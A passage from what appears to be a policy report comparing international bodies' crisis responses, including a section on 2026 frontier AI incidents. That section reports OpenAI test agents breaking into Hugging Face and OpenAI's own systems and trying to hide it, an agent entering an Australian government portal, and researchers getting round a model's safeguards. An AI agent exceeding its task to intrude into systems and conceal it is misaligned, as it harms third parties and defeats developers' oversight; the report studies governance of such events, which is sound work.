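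It is also unclear whether the Swiss would have used the plan if the merger talks had failed. FINMA told the Board's reviewers that it would have ordered the resolution on 19 March, but the parliamentary inquiry could not establish whether it would have done so. The government was also considering temporary nationalisation and a forced sale to UBS, and the inquiry found no sign that the authorities had agreed on a fallback.

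The Swiss finance ministry and central bank both sit in the Plenary, which approved the review. They could have objected to harsher wording, which may help explain why the review treats their decision so gently. The review is more direct about practical problems. American law would have treated the conversion of bonds into shares as a sale of securities, and SEC staff doubted that a bank could prepare the necessary disclosures over a weekend. The review also recommends preparing more than one way to resolve a bank and giving earlier warning to countries outside the crisis management group, especially those in Asia, where markets open first.

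Another weakness was that the Board could not make Switzerland adopt its recommendations. In 2016 it advised governments to set up a public backstop, an emergency source of loans for a bank in resolution. FINMA and the Swiss central bank wanted one by 2018 at the latest. The Swiss government settled the main features of a bill only in spring 2022, and parliament still had not passed it in December 2024.

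### What preparation made possible

The Board had set rules for handling failing banks before the two crises, and it drew lessons from them afterwards. During the emergencies, authorities with money and legal power made the decisions. These were the Fed in 2020 and the Swiss government, central bank and regulator in 2023. The Swiss authorities bypassed the Board in the same limited sense as the Fed had.

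Defenders of the Board can reply, with good evidence, that shared preparation made the home authority's action faster and easier for others to understand. Foreign regulators had discussed the valuations and the draft order for months, and FINMA had told them that a merger was also possible. Swiss officials could create the public backstop in a day because they had already drafted it. The resolution plan probably also strengthened their position with both banks, since having it ready meant they did not have to accept whatever UBS demanded.

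But the crisis management group had planned for a bail-in, not a takeover. Swiss officials had separately asked UBS in October 2022 whether it would take over Credit Suisse, and FINMA had told Credit Suisse in December to prepare for a sale. These national preparations may have done as much as the international ones to make the weekend deal possible. It is clearer that the international work helped the other regulators understand the crisis and made a bail-in available as a second option.

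### Frontier AI and cyber risk in 2026

The Board addressed the risk from frontier AI in 2026, mainly by issuing warnings and preparing guidance. After its Plenary met in London on 1 June, the Financial Stability Board (2026) said that powerful new models might sharply increase cyber risks, and that fixing software vulnerabilities was important but could cause further problems if rushed. At the request of the United States, which held the G20 presidency, the Board had also prepared a report on how financial institutions could use AI responsibly. The final version was due to reach G20 finance ministers in October.

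Later that month, in *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England urged central banks to strengthen their defences and cooperate globally (Breeden, 2026). On 31 August the Financial Stability Board (2026) published a letter to the G20 from its chair, Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England. He asked governments to support the safe release and deployment of AI models "as a priority", and told financial firms to make sure they could recover from attacks. The Board was still considering what steps it could take within its mandate. Because that mandate covers financial regulation, Bailey had to leave any action on the release of AI models to governments.

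## The frontier AI incidents of 2026 and who responded

By the time Bailey wrote to the G20, the United States had already intervened in the release of AI models. In June 2026 it barred foreigners from two models made by Anthropic, an American AI company, and Anthropic shut both down for everyone. In July AI agents built by its rival OpenAI broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. (An agent is an AI program that carries out tasks by itself, such as browsing websites or running code.) In September Australia announced that an OpenAI agent had got into one of its government websites. Companies and national governments handled these events. The UN's AI experts and the Security Council considered the risks in late September.

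### The American order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive work.

Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to both models for every foreign national, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m., according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A US official confirmed in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) that the Commerce Department had sent it.

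The department used its export control powers, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad but can also restrict foreigners' access to it inside the country. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of those powers against a particular frontier model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

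The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It also argued that weaker models already on the market could do what the Amazon report described, and that applying the same standard to every company would halt new releases. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), government testers later agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Most public detail about the dispute comes from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in making the flaw look small. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had already labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare.

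The government eased the ban in stages. On 26 June it approved access to Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the group included over 100 organisations, some of them federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still discussing access to Mythos 5 for its other partners, including the foreign ones.

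The Commerce Department dropped its restrictions after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic had trained a new filter to block the behaviour in the Amazon report. It also promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models, to tell officials quickly about significant ways to bypass its safeguards, and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that the government had been working to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

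Nobody has shown that Fable 5 caused any harm, so this was hardly a serious AI incident. Its cross-border effects came from the response. Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people, and those outside the United States lost access because of an American order to an American company. Neither of Anthropic's statements mentions any consultation with foreign governments about that order. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test the safeguards before launch, but Anthropic's account of how the ban ended names only American agencies and companies.

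The US government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). That request makes it harder to attribute the June order to a feud with one company.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, and it then moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August.

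About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. VOA, citing Reuters, reported that nearly 700 of them took part in the break-in and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems. No human directed the individual steps, so this meets the definition of a serious AI incident regardless of how one judges the damage.

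The firms involved responded fairly quickly. Hugging Face defended itself, partly with a Chinese AI model. Its co-founder Clément Delangue explained that the model had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. OpenAI contained the agents. METR, an independent research organisation that evaluates AI systems, then investigated the agents' behaviour and published its findings in August.

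### The Australian data portal

On 23 September the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told reporters in New York that an OpenAI agent had infiltrated a government health statistics website in June and accessed public and non-public files. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites, including the Australian one, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

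This incident comes closest of the year's events to the hospital example, because it involved a company in one country, a government system in another and an agent that nobody had sent there. It was much milder, since Albanese spoke of files and not of services that had stopped working. But about three months passed between the intrusion and his announcement, and even a forum with perfect rules could not have acted in that time unless somebody had told it privately.

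| Event | When the developer knew | When those affected knew | Who decided the response | International bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5**, 12–30 June | Anthropic received the order on 12 June | Anthropic announced the shutdown the same day | The US government; Anthropic extended the ban to all users | None named in Anthropic's accounts |
| **Break-in at Hugging Face**, 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July | Hugging Face and OpenAI | The UN's scientific panel published a brief on 21 September; the Security Council met on 23 September |
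| **Australian data portal**, June | By 23 September | By 23 September, when Albanese announced it | The Australian government made it public | The Security Council was meeting that day on AI in general |

### The UN panel's brief

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 experts serve in a personal capacity, and the UN does not review or approve their findings. They write reports for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting open to all member states. The Dialogue's first session was due to take place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, a few days before the attack on Hugging Face.

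The panel devoted its first thematic brief to that attack. Researchers had long warned that three conditions could together lead to a loss of control: a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what the developers intended), the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that all three had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The panel concluded that stopping these agents did not guarantee that people could stop more capable ones, but it did not predict a severe loss of control or estimate how likely one was.

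The AI panel's brief, written ten weeks after the incident, drew on the two companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and wider research. Unlike the OPCW's inspectors in Syria, the panel relied on investigations by others. Its mandate is to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the brief describes how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity handle accidents and leaves the choice to governments.

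No single company or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern, according to the page introducing the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. This is an argument for pooling reports, but it doesn't imply that the body that pools them should also give orders.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel misdescribed the break-in, which they consider chiefly a failure of corporate oversight. They argue that treating it as a technical mystery distracts from well-tried rules on company liability. Their criticism of the panel's emphasis is fair, but the panel did not ignore the company's basic failures. It said in its release that the immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked, then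 turned to what it called the graver concern about how companies train agents.

How the break-in is described affects who controls the response. If it was corporate negligence, American courts and regulators are the obvious bodies to handle it. If it was an early case of a danger that could spread across borders, other governments have a stronger claim to take part. Bellamy and Williams similarly observed that regional bodies gain influence over a crisis by describing it early. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, backed the panel's brief the same day and noted a call from a group of 22 countries to explore a new international institution.

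### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

France, which held the Council's presidency that month, called a ministerial briefing on frontier AI. It was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France argued that AI was a threat to peace, and therefore a matter for the Council, because it makes expertise in cyber, biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain.

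Three of the four invited speakers asked for better reporting of incidents. Bengio wanted a common definition of an AI incident and a shared reporting mechanism, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for accurate and rapid systems to report and classify incidents, and for secure channels between governments, technical experts and the operators of critical infrastructure. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also wanted an international mechanism for reporting serious incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Under all of these proposals, a model's developer or home state would still make the decisions about it.

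The governments disagreed about how far international cooperation on AI should go. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, urged countries to write common rules within the UN and set up a global mechanism for governing AI. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, answered that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He thought bodies like the Council should share best practices that help countries build their own expertise. President Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

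China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* reports that he also accused "certain major Powers" of seeking "digital hegemony" and pressing other countries to choose their technology over China's. "Emergency response" is a broad term that could cover anything from a shared contact list to a team of inspectors. Fu was clearer about companies, saying that the tech giants should accept legal regulation and public oversight.

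According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, Russia's deputy ambassador said that states should decide at national level how to keep AI under human control, and that any international dialogue must be intergovernmental, inclusive and based on consensus. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, wanted governments to strengthen their defences against AI accidents, and said Britain would put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027.

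In New York, the United States objected to letting anyone else make decisions about controlling AI, though it was willing to make them itself. Three months earlier, it had forced a model off the market with a letter, with worldwide effects. It could also veto any resolution that tried to bind its companies.

### Absence rather than takeover

No international body was responsible for AI incidents in 2026, so the powerful actors in these three events had none to bypass. The UN panel may not recommend policies, and the Global Dialogue was new. In the earlier cases, the African Union had its roadmap for Libya and the European Community had its peace conference on Yugoslavia, which gave each some claim to be in charge.

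In its accounts of the June order, Anthropic does not mention several other organisations that work on AI, including the OECD, the G7, the EU's AI Office and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links national testing institutes. The omission is weak evidence of what they did, since officials may have talked among themselves without telling the company. But it suggests that none of them made the decisions in June, because Anthropic listed the conditions for Fable 5's return and would probably have named any body that set one.

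The closest parallel among the historical cases is the Financial Stability Board in March 2020, when nobody expected it to supply dollars. Similarly, no international body had the power to order Fable 5 back online in June 2026.

So the events provide little evidence about whether an AI forum would keep control once it existed, and more about what a developer's home state can do without one. With one letter, the US government made Anthropic switch off its best models within a few hours. Australia had no such power over OpenAI, and other countries could not make Washington restore their access to Fable 5. A forum would start with that inequality whatever voting rule it used.

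### The US–China incident channel

Trump hosted the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Washington the day after the Security Council meeting. By the end of the week the two governments had agreed, without going through the UN, to set up a line of communication for AI incidents and hold regular talks on the technology. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had pressed for the channel when he met Chinese officials the weekend before.

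The two announcements nearly match. China's foreign ministry wrote that the leaders had agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House promised a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", short for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The White House said in its fact sheet that both sides had agreed to that term, but the Chinese statement used "AI". Both governments described a dialogue on "risks and benefits", with the next exchange in or by November. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

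Neither wording specifies how serious an event must be before one government tells the other. It is also unclear who would make and receive the call, and what they would have to disclose. Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, asked whether a stolen model, an intrusion by an AI system or a market crash would count as an incident. The experts interviewed by VOA unintentionally showed that the answer matters a good deal.

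Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If the Australian portal had been Chinese, the United States would have had to notify Beijing under Triolo's test, but probably not under Chan's, since the agent only read files.

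After the June shutdown, Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other American companies began drafting a threshold for a narrower problem, attackers getting around a model's safeguards. The draft scores each method by how much ability an attacker gains, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes and how easy it is to find. Anthropic argued for the scale on the grounds that governments had no agreed standard for when to act. The scale would not help much with an agent that leaves a test on its own, because no attacker is involved.

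According to Triolo, both governments would first have to require their big AI companies to report serious incidents, because they cannot pass on warnings they have not received. They would also need technical staff to run the channel. The Hugging Face case suggests that even this might be too slow, because OpenAI itself took about a week to work out that the agents were its own.

Chinese labs may have further to go in disclosing incidents. In October a group of security researchers reported a "fleet" of agents linked to Tencent, a Chinese technology company, seeking information from a map app. Tencent's AI division replied that some agents had shown "unintended web-browsing behavior", but that it had found no deliberate targeting or coordination. Chan thinks Chinese labs are afraid to reveal anything that might hurt their reputation abroad, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss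 AI safety* (2026). If he is right, the lack of reported Chinese incidents is weak evidence that few have occurred.

The best argument for the channel is that it could prevent a misunderstanding. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, pointed out that if runaway agents entered sensitive American or Chinese systems, neither government had a clear way to assure the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack. Melanie Sisson of Brookings said that both leaders should be told quickly about any incident involving nuclear command systems. That is a good reason to have a telephone line even if the two governments never agree on anything else about AI. The line would not help countries outside the agreement, such as Australia.

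Few of the experts expected more than this. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September summit might already have achieved nearly as much as relations between the two countries would allow. For Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University, the realistic short-term goal was a conversation about how each country views the risks. Chan considered a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

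### After the Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November, more than six weeks after the agreement, Bessent still described the channel as something the two sides planned to create. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping those models under human control. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not say in his prepared remarks whether the channel was working. The two governments were supposed to work out the details at the APEC summit in Shenzhen the following week.

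Trump's general view of regulation had not changed much by then. "I don't mind guardrails," he told CBS News that month, but he did not want them to put the United States "in a deep second position". He wrongly added that China had no guardrails. Beijing has detailed rules on how companies may use AI.

Trump and Xi met on 19 November. The Chinese account included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI and drug controls, but the two sides announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The White House had not released its own account when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared later that week. The pledge does not show that anyone has staffed the channel or agreed on what to report through it.

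The rivalry over technology continued during the talks. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened its export controls to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American AI chips through data centres in other countries, and China threatened countermeasures. The dispute need not end the channel. Triolo thought the channel could be useful precisely when tension was high, provided each side protected the sensitive information it received. The leaders were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

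## What the cases share, where they differ and what explains it

Each of the seven historical cases involved an established international body, unlike the AI incidents of 2026. The table compares the historical cases, with a separate row for each crisis.

| Body and crisis | Who took charge first? | Where did the members disagree? | Who set the terms? | Whose money, troops or means? | What was left to the body? | Outcome |
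|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **European Community, Yugoslavia** | The Community | Troops and recognition | The Community, then the UN, then the United States and its partners | The UN's, then NATO's | Monitors and a nominal share in the talks | Kept control in Slovenia; then hand-over; then bypass, ratified afterwards |
| **African Union, Libya** | The Security Council, with sanctions | Mediation or support for force | The Council and the intervening states | NATO's | A plan the rebels rejected | Bypass |
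| **Arab League, Libya** | The Security Council, with sanctions | Foreign intervention | The Council and the intervening states | NATO's | A right to be notified | Hand-over |
| **ASEAN, East Timor** | The UN and Indonesia | Never put to a decision | The Security Council, with Indonesia's consent | Mainly Australia's | No collective role | Mild bypass |
| **ASEAN, Myanmar** | ASEAN | Isolating or engaging the army | ASEAN; China in northern Shan State | ASEAN's aid; China's border controls | An envoy, aid and seats at meetings | Bypass in Shan State; close to blockage elsewhere |
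| **ASEAN, Thai–Cambodian border** | Malaysia, as chair | Territory, blame and mediation | The two governments, with outside help | American trade pressure; ASEAN observers | Monitoring | Shared control |
| **OSCE, Ukraine** | Individual members, then the OSCE | Russia against most others | The Normandy governments | The OSCE's | Monitoring until 2022, fact-finding since | Ratification, then bypass |
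| **OSCE, Nagorno-Karabakh** | The OSCE | The region's status | Three co-chairs, then Russia, then the United States | Russian peacekeepers | Closing its own group | Hand-over, then bypass, then ratification |
| **ECOWAS, The Gambia** | ECOWAS | Very little | ECOWAS | Mainly Senegal's and Nigeria's | The whole mission | Kept control |
| **ECOWAS, Niger** | ECOWAS | Whether to invade | ECOWAS, but the junta refused | Troops that never left | Sanctions, mostly lifted later | Close to blockage |
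| **ECOWAS, Benin** | Benin and Nigeria | No open dispute | Benin | Mainly Nigeria's | A regional mandate | Shared control |
| **OPCW, Syria's stockpile** | The United States and Russia | Little, in 2013 | The United States and Russia | Mainly American money; several states' ships and trucks | Inspection | Ratification |
| **OPCW, blame for attacks** | The Security Council | Whether to name attackers | A two-thirds majority | The OPCW's budget | The investigation | Kept control, by voting |
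| **Financial Stability Board, 2020** | The Federal Reserve | No dispute | The Federal Reserve | The Federal Reserve's dollars | Sharing information, a review | Limited bypass |
| **Financial Stability Board, 2023** | The Swiss authorities | No dispute within the Board | The Swiss authorities | Swiss public money | Standards beforehand, a review afterwards | Limited bypass |
| **Frontier AI incidents, 2026** | Companies and the US government | No body to disagree in | The US government and companies | Mainly the companies' | A UN panel's brief | None of the five |

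The bodies seldom supplied the money or the force, and most ended up monitoring, inspecting or conducting a review. They wrote the terms alone in only five cases: Slovenia, Myanmar, The Gambia, Niger and the 2018 decision on chemical attacks. Nobody carried out the terms in Myanmar or Niger. The bodies succeeded in Slovenia and The Gambia, where no powerful state wanted a different result. The 2018 decision is the exception, since Russia opposed it and lost the vote.

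ECOWAS used the same voting procedure in The Gambia, where it kept control, and in Niger, where it failed, so the decision rule can't explain all the outcomes in the table. Three theories focus instead on what powerful states do around the rule.

### Steering from inside

*In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (Steinberg, 2002) examines how consensus worked in the WTO and its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). In what Steinberg calls law-based bargaining, members negotiate as formal equals and benefit roughly equally. In power-based bargaining, strong states use pressure unrelated to the rules. No member objects at the end, but the gains are uneven and some members may be worse off.

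Steinberg found that trade rounds opened with law-based bargaining and closed with power-based bargaining. At the end of the round that created the WTO, the United States and the European Community withdrew from the old agreement and joined the new organisation, so any country that refused the new package risked losing the trade rights it already had. Consensus suited the two powers because weaker members' objections showed them what those members could not accept, and they could draft with that in mind. Steinberg calls the practice "organized hypocrisy" because the procedure treats states as equals while the outcomes reflect their unequal power.

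This describes the rows marked "ratification" well. The OPCW's Executive Council adopted a text that two of its members had written, and all 57 OSCE states closed the Minsk Group on terms agreed in Washington.

The theory explains much less about bypass. A state that can steer a consensus body has little reason to go around it, yet more rows in the table show a bypass than a ratification. The WTO has also become a difficult case for the theory. Goldstein and Sykes describe an informal American exit from the organisation under Trump, after two decades of frustration in both parties, and they count consensus decision-making among the causes. One likely reason is that the United States and Europe lost the influence they had when the trade rounds Steinberg discusses closed. By 2011 Brazil, India and China could hold out for concessions on farm trade, and the round then under way had stalled.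 Steering a consensus body appears to require a small group of powers that agree with each other and dominate everyone else.

### Overriding the rules when the stakes are high

Stone, in *Controlling Institutions* (2011), explains why a strong state would usually follow a body's rules but sometimes set them aside. Any state with good alternatives will break a promise to obey the rules if it cares enough about the issue. The other members know this, so they tolerate informal ways for the strong state to get what it wants in an emergency. In exchange, it stays in the organisation and leaves routine business to the formal rules. In the last chapter, Stone describes voting and informal influence as alternative ways of making decisions within the same organisation.

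A state that uses its privileges too often makes the organisation less legitimate and therefore less useful to that state. Stone thought this had happened to the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which leaned so far towards American preferences that it lost much of its standing in developing countries. The opposite danger is that the organisation becomes irrelevant. The United States bypassed the UN Security Council when the Council failed to support American policy in the former Yugoslavia and Iraq.

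Stone tested the theory on the IMF, using its archives, interviews with staff and directors, and its records of the conditions it attached to loans. If the theory is right, American influence should appear as exceptions to the rules, made only when a country important to the United States urgently needs money. Stone examined this prediction in five financial crises, in Mexico, Indonesia, South Korea, Russia and Argentina.

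Several cases fit this pattern. Russia renewed the OSCE's monitoring mission for years and ended it weeks after launching a full-scale invasion. The Financial Stability Board's members followed its standards in their routine supervision of Credit Suisse, then made their own decisions over one weekend. In the OSCE, however, Russia used the veto that every member has, so it did not need any informal privilege.

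OPCW members turned to their formal voting rule only when the dispute over Syria became serious, the reverse of the expected order. In a crisis, a majority of states can use written rules to get its way, although powerful states can also bypass them.

Applying the theory to history also requires judging the stakes separately from whether a powerful state broke the rules. Inferring high stakes from the rule-breaking itself would mean that no event could ever count against the theory. Stone's IMF study avoids this by identifying the important borrowers and the urgent cases independently of the result. Nobody has done the same for the crises in the table.

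### What a state can get on its own

Voeten (2001), in *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action*, uses game theory to study bargaining between a superpower and other states that each hold a veto. If the superpower can act outside the Council, alone or with an ally, the others will accept proposals they would otherwise veto, because they would rather influence the action than have no say in it. The superpower does not usually get exactly what it wants, since it also gains from an agreement. But if the others are unsure whether it would act outside the Council, they may refuse too much, and the superpower may then act without them in a way that all of them would have preferred to avoid.

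The agreement on Syria's stockpile follows this pattern closely. The United States could have bombed Syria without the OPCW, but it settled for a deal that removed the declared chemicals and did not say who carried out the Ghouta attack. In December 1991 Germany could recognise Slovenia and Croatia alone, and its partners agreed to a common date for recognition, with conditions.

The two rounds of fighting between Thailand and Cambodia are a better test because the countries, the chair and the American president were the same in both. Trump's pressure worked in July 2025, before he had settled the tariffs, and failed in December. Other things had also changed by then, so the comparison only suggests that his leverage made the difference. The Contact Group's long deadlock over Bosnia supports the same explanation, because Britain and France could undercut an American threat to bomb by withdrawing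 their soldiers.

An outside option can be another group of countries as well as unilateral action. Stone notes that the leading power could gain leverage within the G7 by threatening to move a discussion to a different group. Western governments used the Arab League and the Security Council in much the same way over Libya, so they did not need to bargain with the African Union. We can therefore infer little from Voeten's model about what the AU might have obtained.

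In most of the Myanmar case, several states had the means to do more than ASEAN did, but none wanted to enough. Voeten's theory explains more of the table than the other two if we add the condition that someone able to act must also want to. Steinberg better explains what the resulting texts look like, and Stone better explains why a state may obey a body for years and then stop.

### An illustration with five members

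This example uses invented numbers, not figures from Voeten's article. Suppose a five-member body chooses a response to a crisis on a scale from 0 (doing nothing) to 10. The members prefer 1, 3, 4, 6 and 10. Each member's loss is the distance between the actual response and the one it prefers, so the member that prefers 4 loses 2 if the response is 6. If the body fails to decide, the response is 0. Members accept any proposal that leaves them no worse off than a response of 0 would.

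The member at 1 loses 1 from inaction and would lose the same from a response of 2, so 2 is the most it will accept. By the same reasoning, the member at 3 will accept up to 6, the member at 4 up to 8, and the other two anything on the scale. Consensus requires all five members, so the body can adopt a response of at most 2. A two-thirds rule requires four votes, so the other four can outvote the member at 1 and adopt a response of up to 6.

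Now suppose the member at 10 is a strong state that can impose 10 by itself, at a cost of 5. Its loss from acting alone is 5. Consensus offers it at best a response of 2, a loss of 8, so it gains by leaving. The two-thirds rule offers it 6, a loss of only 4, so it stays. The result depends on the cost:

| Cost of acting alone | Consensus (best offer 2, loss 8) | Two-thirds rule (best offer 6, loss 4) |
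|---|---|---|
| **Below 4** | Leaves | Leaves |
| **Between 4 and 8** | Leaves | Stays |
| **Above 8** | Stays | Stays |

So far the other members have compared each proposal with 0. Once they believe that the strong state will act, they have to compare it with 10, where they would lose 9, 7, 6 and 4. If someone now proposes 7, the strong state loses 3 instead of the 5 it would lose by acting alone, and the member at 1 loses 6 instead of 9. All five are better off than if the strong state acted alone, so the body adopts 7 by consensus, although the member at 1 would have blocked anything above 2 when it was comparing proposals with 0. This is ratification, and it could produce any response between 5 and 10, so whoever writes the draft has a great deal of influence.

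If the others don't believe the threat, they hold out for 2 and the strong state imposes 10, a bypass that leaves every member worse off than at 7. A veto protects the member at 1 only as long as the alternative is inaction.

The model leaves out several things that mattered in the cases. It treats the cost of acting alone as fixed, but the body's decision can change it. Thompson argues in *Coercion Through IOs* that powerful states often work through a neutral organisation because foreign leaders and their publics learn something from its approval about the state's intentions and the likely consequences. A state that acts after a refusal may therefore have less support. If a refusal raised the strong state's cost from 5 to 9, that state would stay even under consensus.

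The model's single scale is also too simple. The African Union wanted talks in Libya, and a scale of more or less bombing has no place for that option. The model also leaves out members who lose a vote and then refuse to carry out the decision, and cases where two strong states want opposite things. It assumes that the strong state wants more action than the rest. Majority voting doesn't help when a state instead has the power to keep the response at 0 whatever the body decides, as Russia did wherever its troops kept the OSCE's monitors out.

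### How quickly organisations respond

Case studies can't show whether such patterns are general, but a few larger studies cover parts of the question. Hardt (2013), in *Keep Friends Close, but Colleagues Closer*, measured how long four regional organisations took to get peace operations started on the ground after the UN Security Council or the host country asked for them. The data covered seventy civilian and military operations between 1991 and 2009, excluding fact-finding missions. Hardt also interviewed fifty ambassadors and asked how often they talked to each other outside formal meetings.

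| Organisation | Average months to start an operation | Average informal contacts per week |
|---|---|---|
| **African Union** | 3.84 | 6.60 |
| **Organization of American States** | 4.28 | 6.20 |
| **OSCE** | 4.49 | 6.22 |
| **European Union** | 6.17 | 5.38 |

The richest of the four organisations was the slowest. Every member had a veto in all four, so the formal rule cannot explain the difference in speed, which Hardt attributes largely to personal trust. About 91 per cent of the ambassadors said friendships with colleagues mattered significantly to their decisions, and 85 per cent said their most important negotiations took place informally. The EU's ambassadors met formally every other day on average and had little wish to see each other in the evening. When Cyprus blocked the use of NATO equipment in an EU mission against piracy, a friendship between two representatives helped them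 find a way for the mission to go ahead.

The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. The EU's difference from the others was significant only at the 0.08 level, not the usual 0.05. With only four organisations, it is also hard to separate the effect of friendship from that of other differences between, say, the EU and the African Union. Hardt's later book, *Time to React*, used 61 operations, but the Global Observatory's review of it, *New Book Suggests Rigid Norms Delay Crisis Response Times* (2014), points out that the study did not control for the kind of operation. Governments may well think longer about sending a battalion than about sending a few civilians. The review adds that troops who arrive quickly but without enough rifles may not be much use.

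Part of the delay may come before or after the decision itself. According to Lundgren, Oksamytna and Coleman, in *Only as fast as its troop contributors*, the UN often fails to deploy peacekeepers rapidly, and it relies on member states for troops because it has no standing army. *Evaluating crisis response speed of international organisations* proposes separately timing how long it takes to recognise a crisis, decide on measures and carry them out. Hardt's measure combines the last two stages and starts only after somebody has asked for help, so it would leave out a delay like the one before Australia announced the intrusion into its data portal.

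Smaller groups are often quicker. Maastricht University's *Ad hoc crisis responses* attributes this to their lack of bureaucracy and their members' shared goal. The shared goal is essential, as the Contact Group's deadlock shows.

### Mediation, deference and the pandemic

Hansen, Mitchell and Nemeth (2008), in *IO Mediation of Interstate Conflicts*, asked which organisations succeed in settling disputes between states. They used records of territorial claims from 1816 to 2001, and of maritime and river claims from 1900 to 2001, in the Americas, Europe and the Middle East. They rated each organisation's machinery from 1, for little more than meetings and a secretariat, to 3, for formal means of mediation, arbitration and enforcement. Global organisations averaged 2.62 and regional ones 1.98. Members of regional organisations had been democracies for an average of 36.4 years, compared with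 9.4 years for members of global ones.

The disputing states were more likely to reach an agreement if the organisation had more democratic members, if it had more institutional machinery, and if it used binding methods such as arbitration. The similarity of members' foreign policies made no consistent difference. This is compatible with the Yugoslavia case, where disagreement among the European Community's twelve governments explains so much, because the study measured general similarity. The twelve were close allies who agreed on most things in 1991, but they still disagreed about recognising Croatia.

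Hansen and colleagues also cite earlier work by Mitchell and Hensel, in which agreements reached through an organisation's non-binding efforts fared worse than those the parties made on their own. That resembles the series of broken ceasefires in Yugoslavia. Binding methods may be less effective than they appear, because states that agree to arbitration are probably readier to settle in the first place. Hansen and colleagues also measure whether two states reached a settlement, not who controlled the response, and their data do not cover Africa or South-East Asia.

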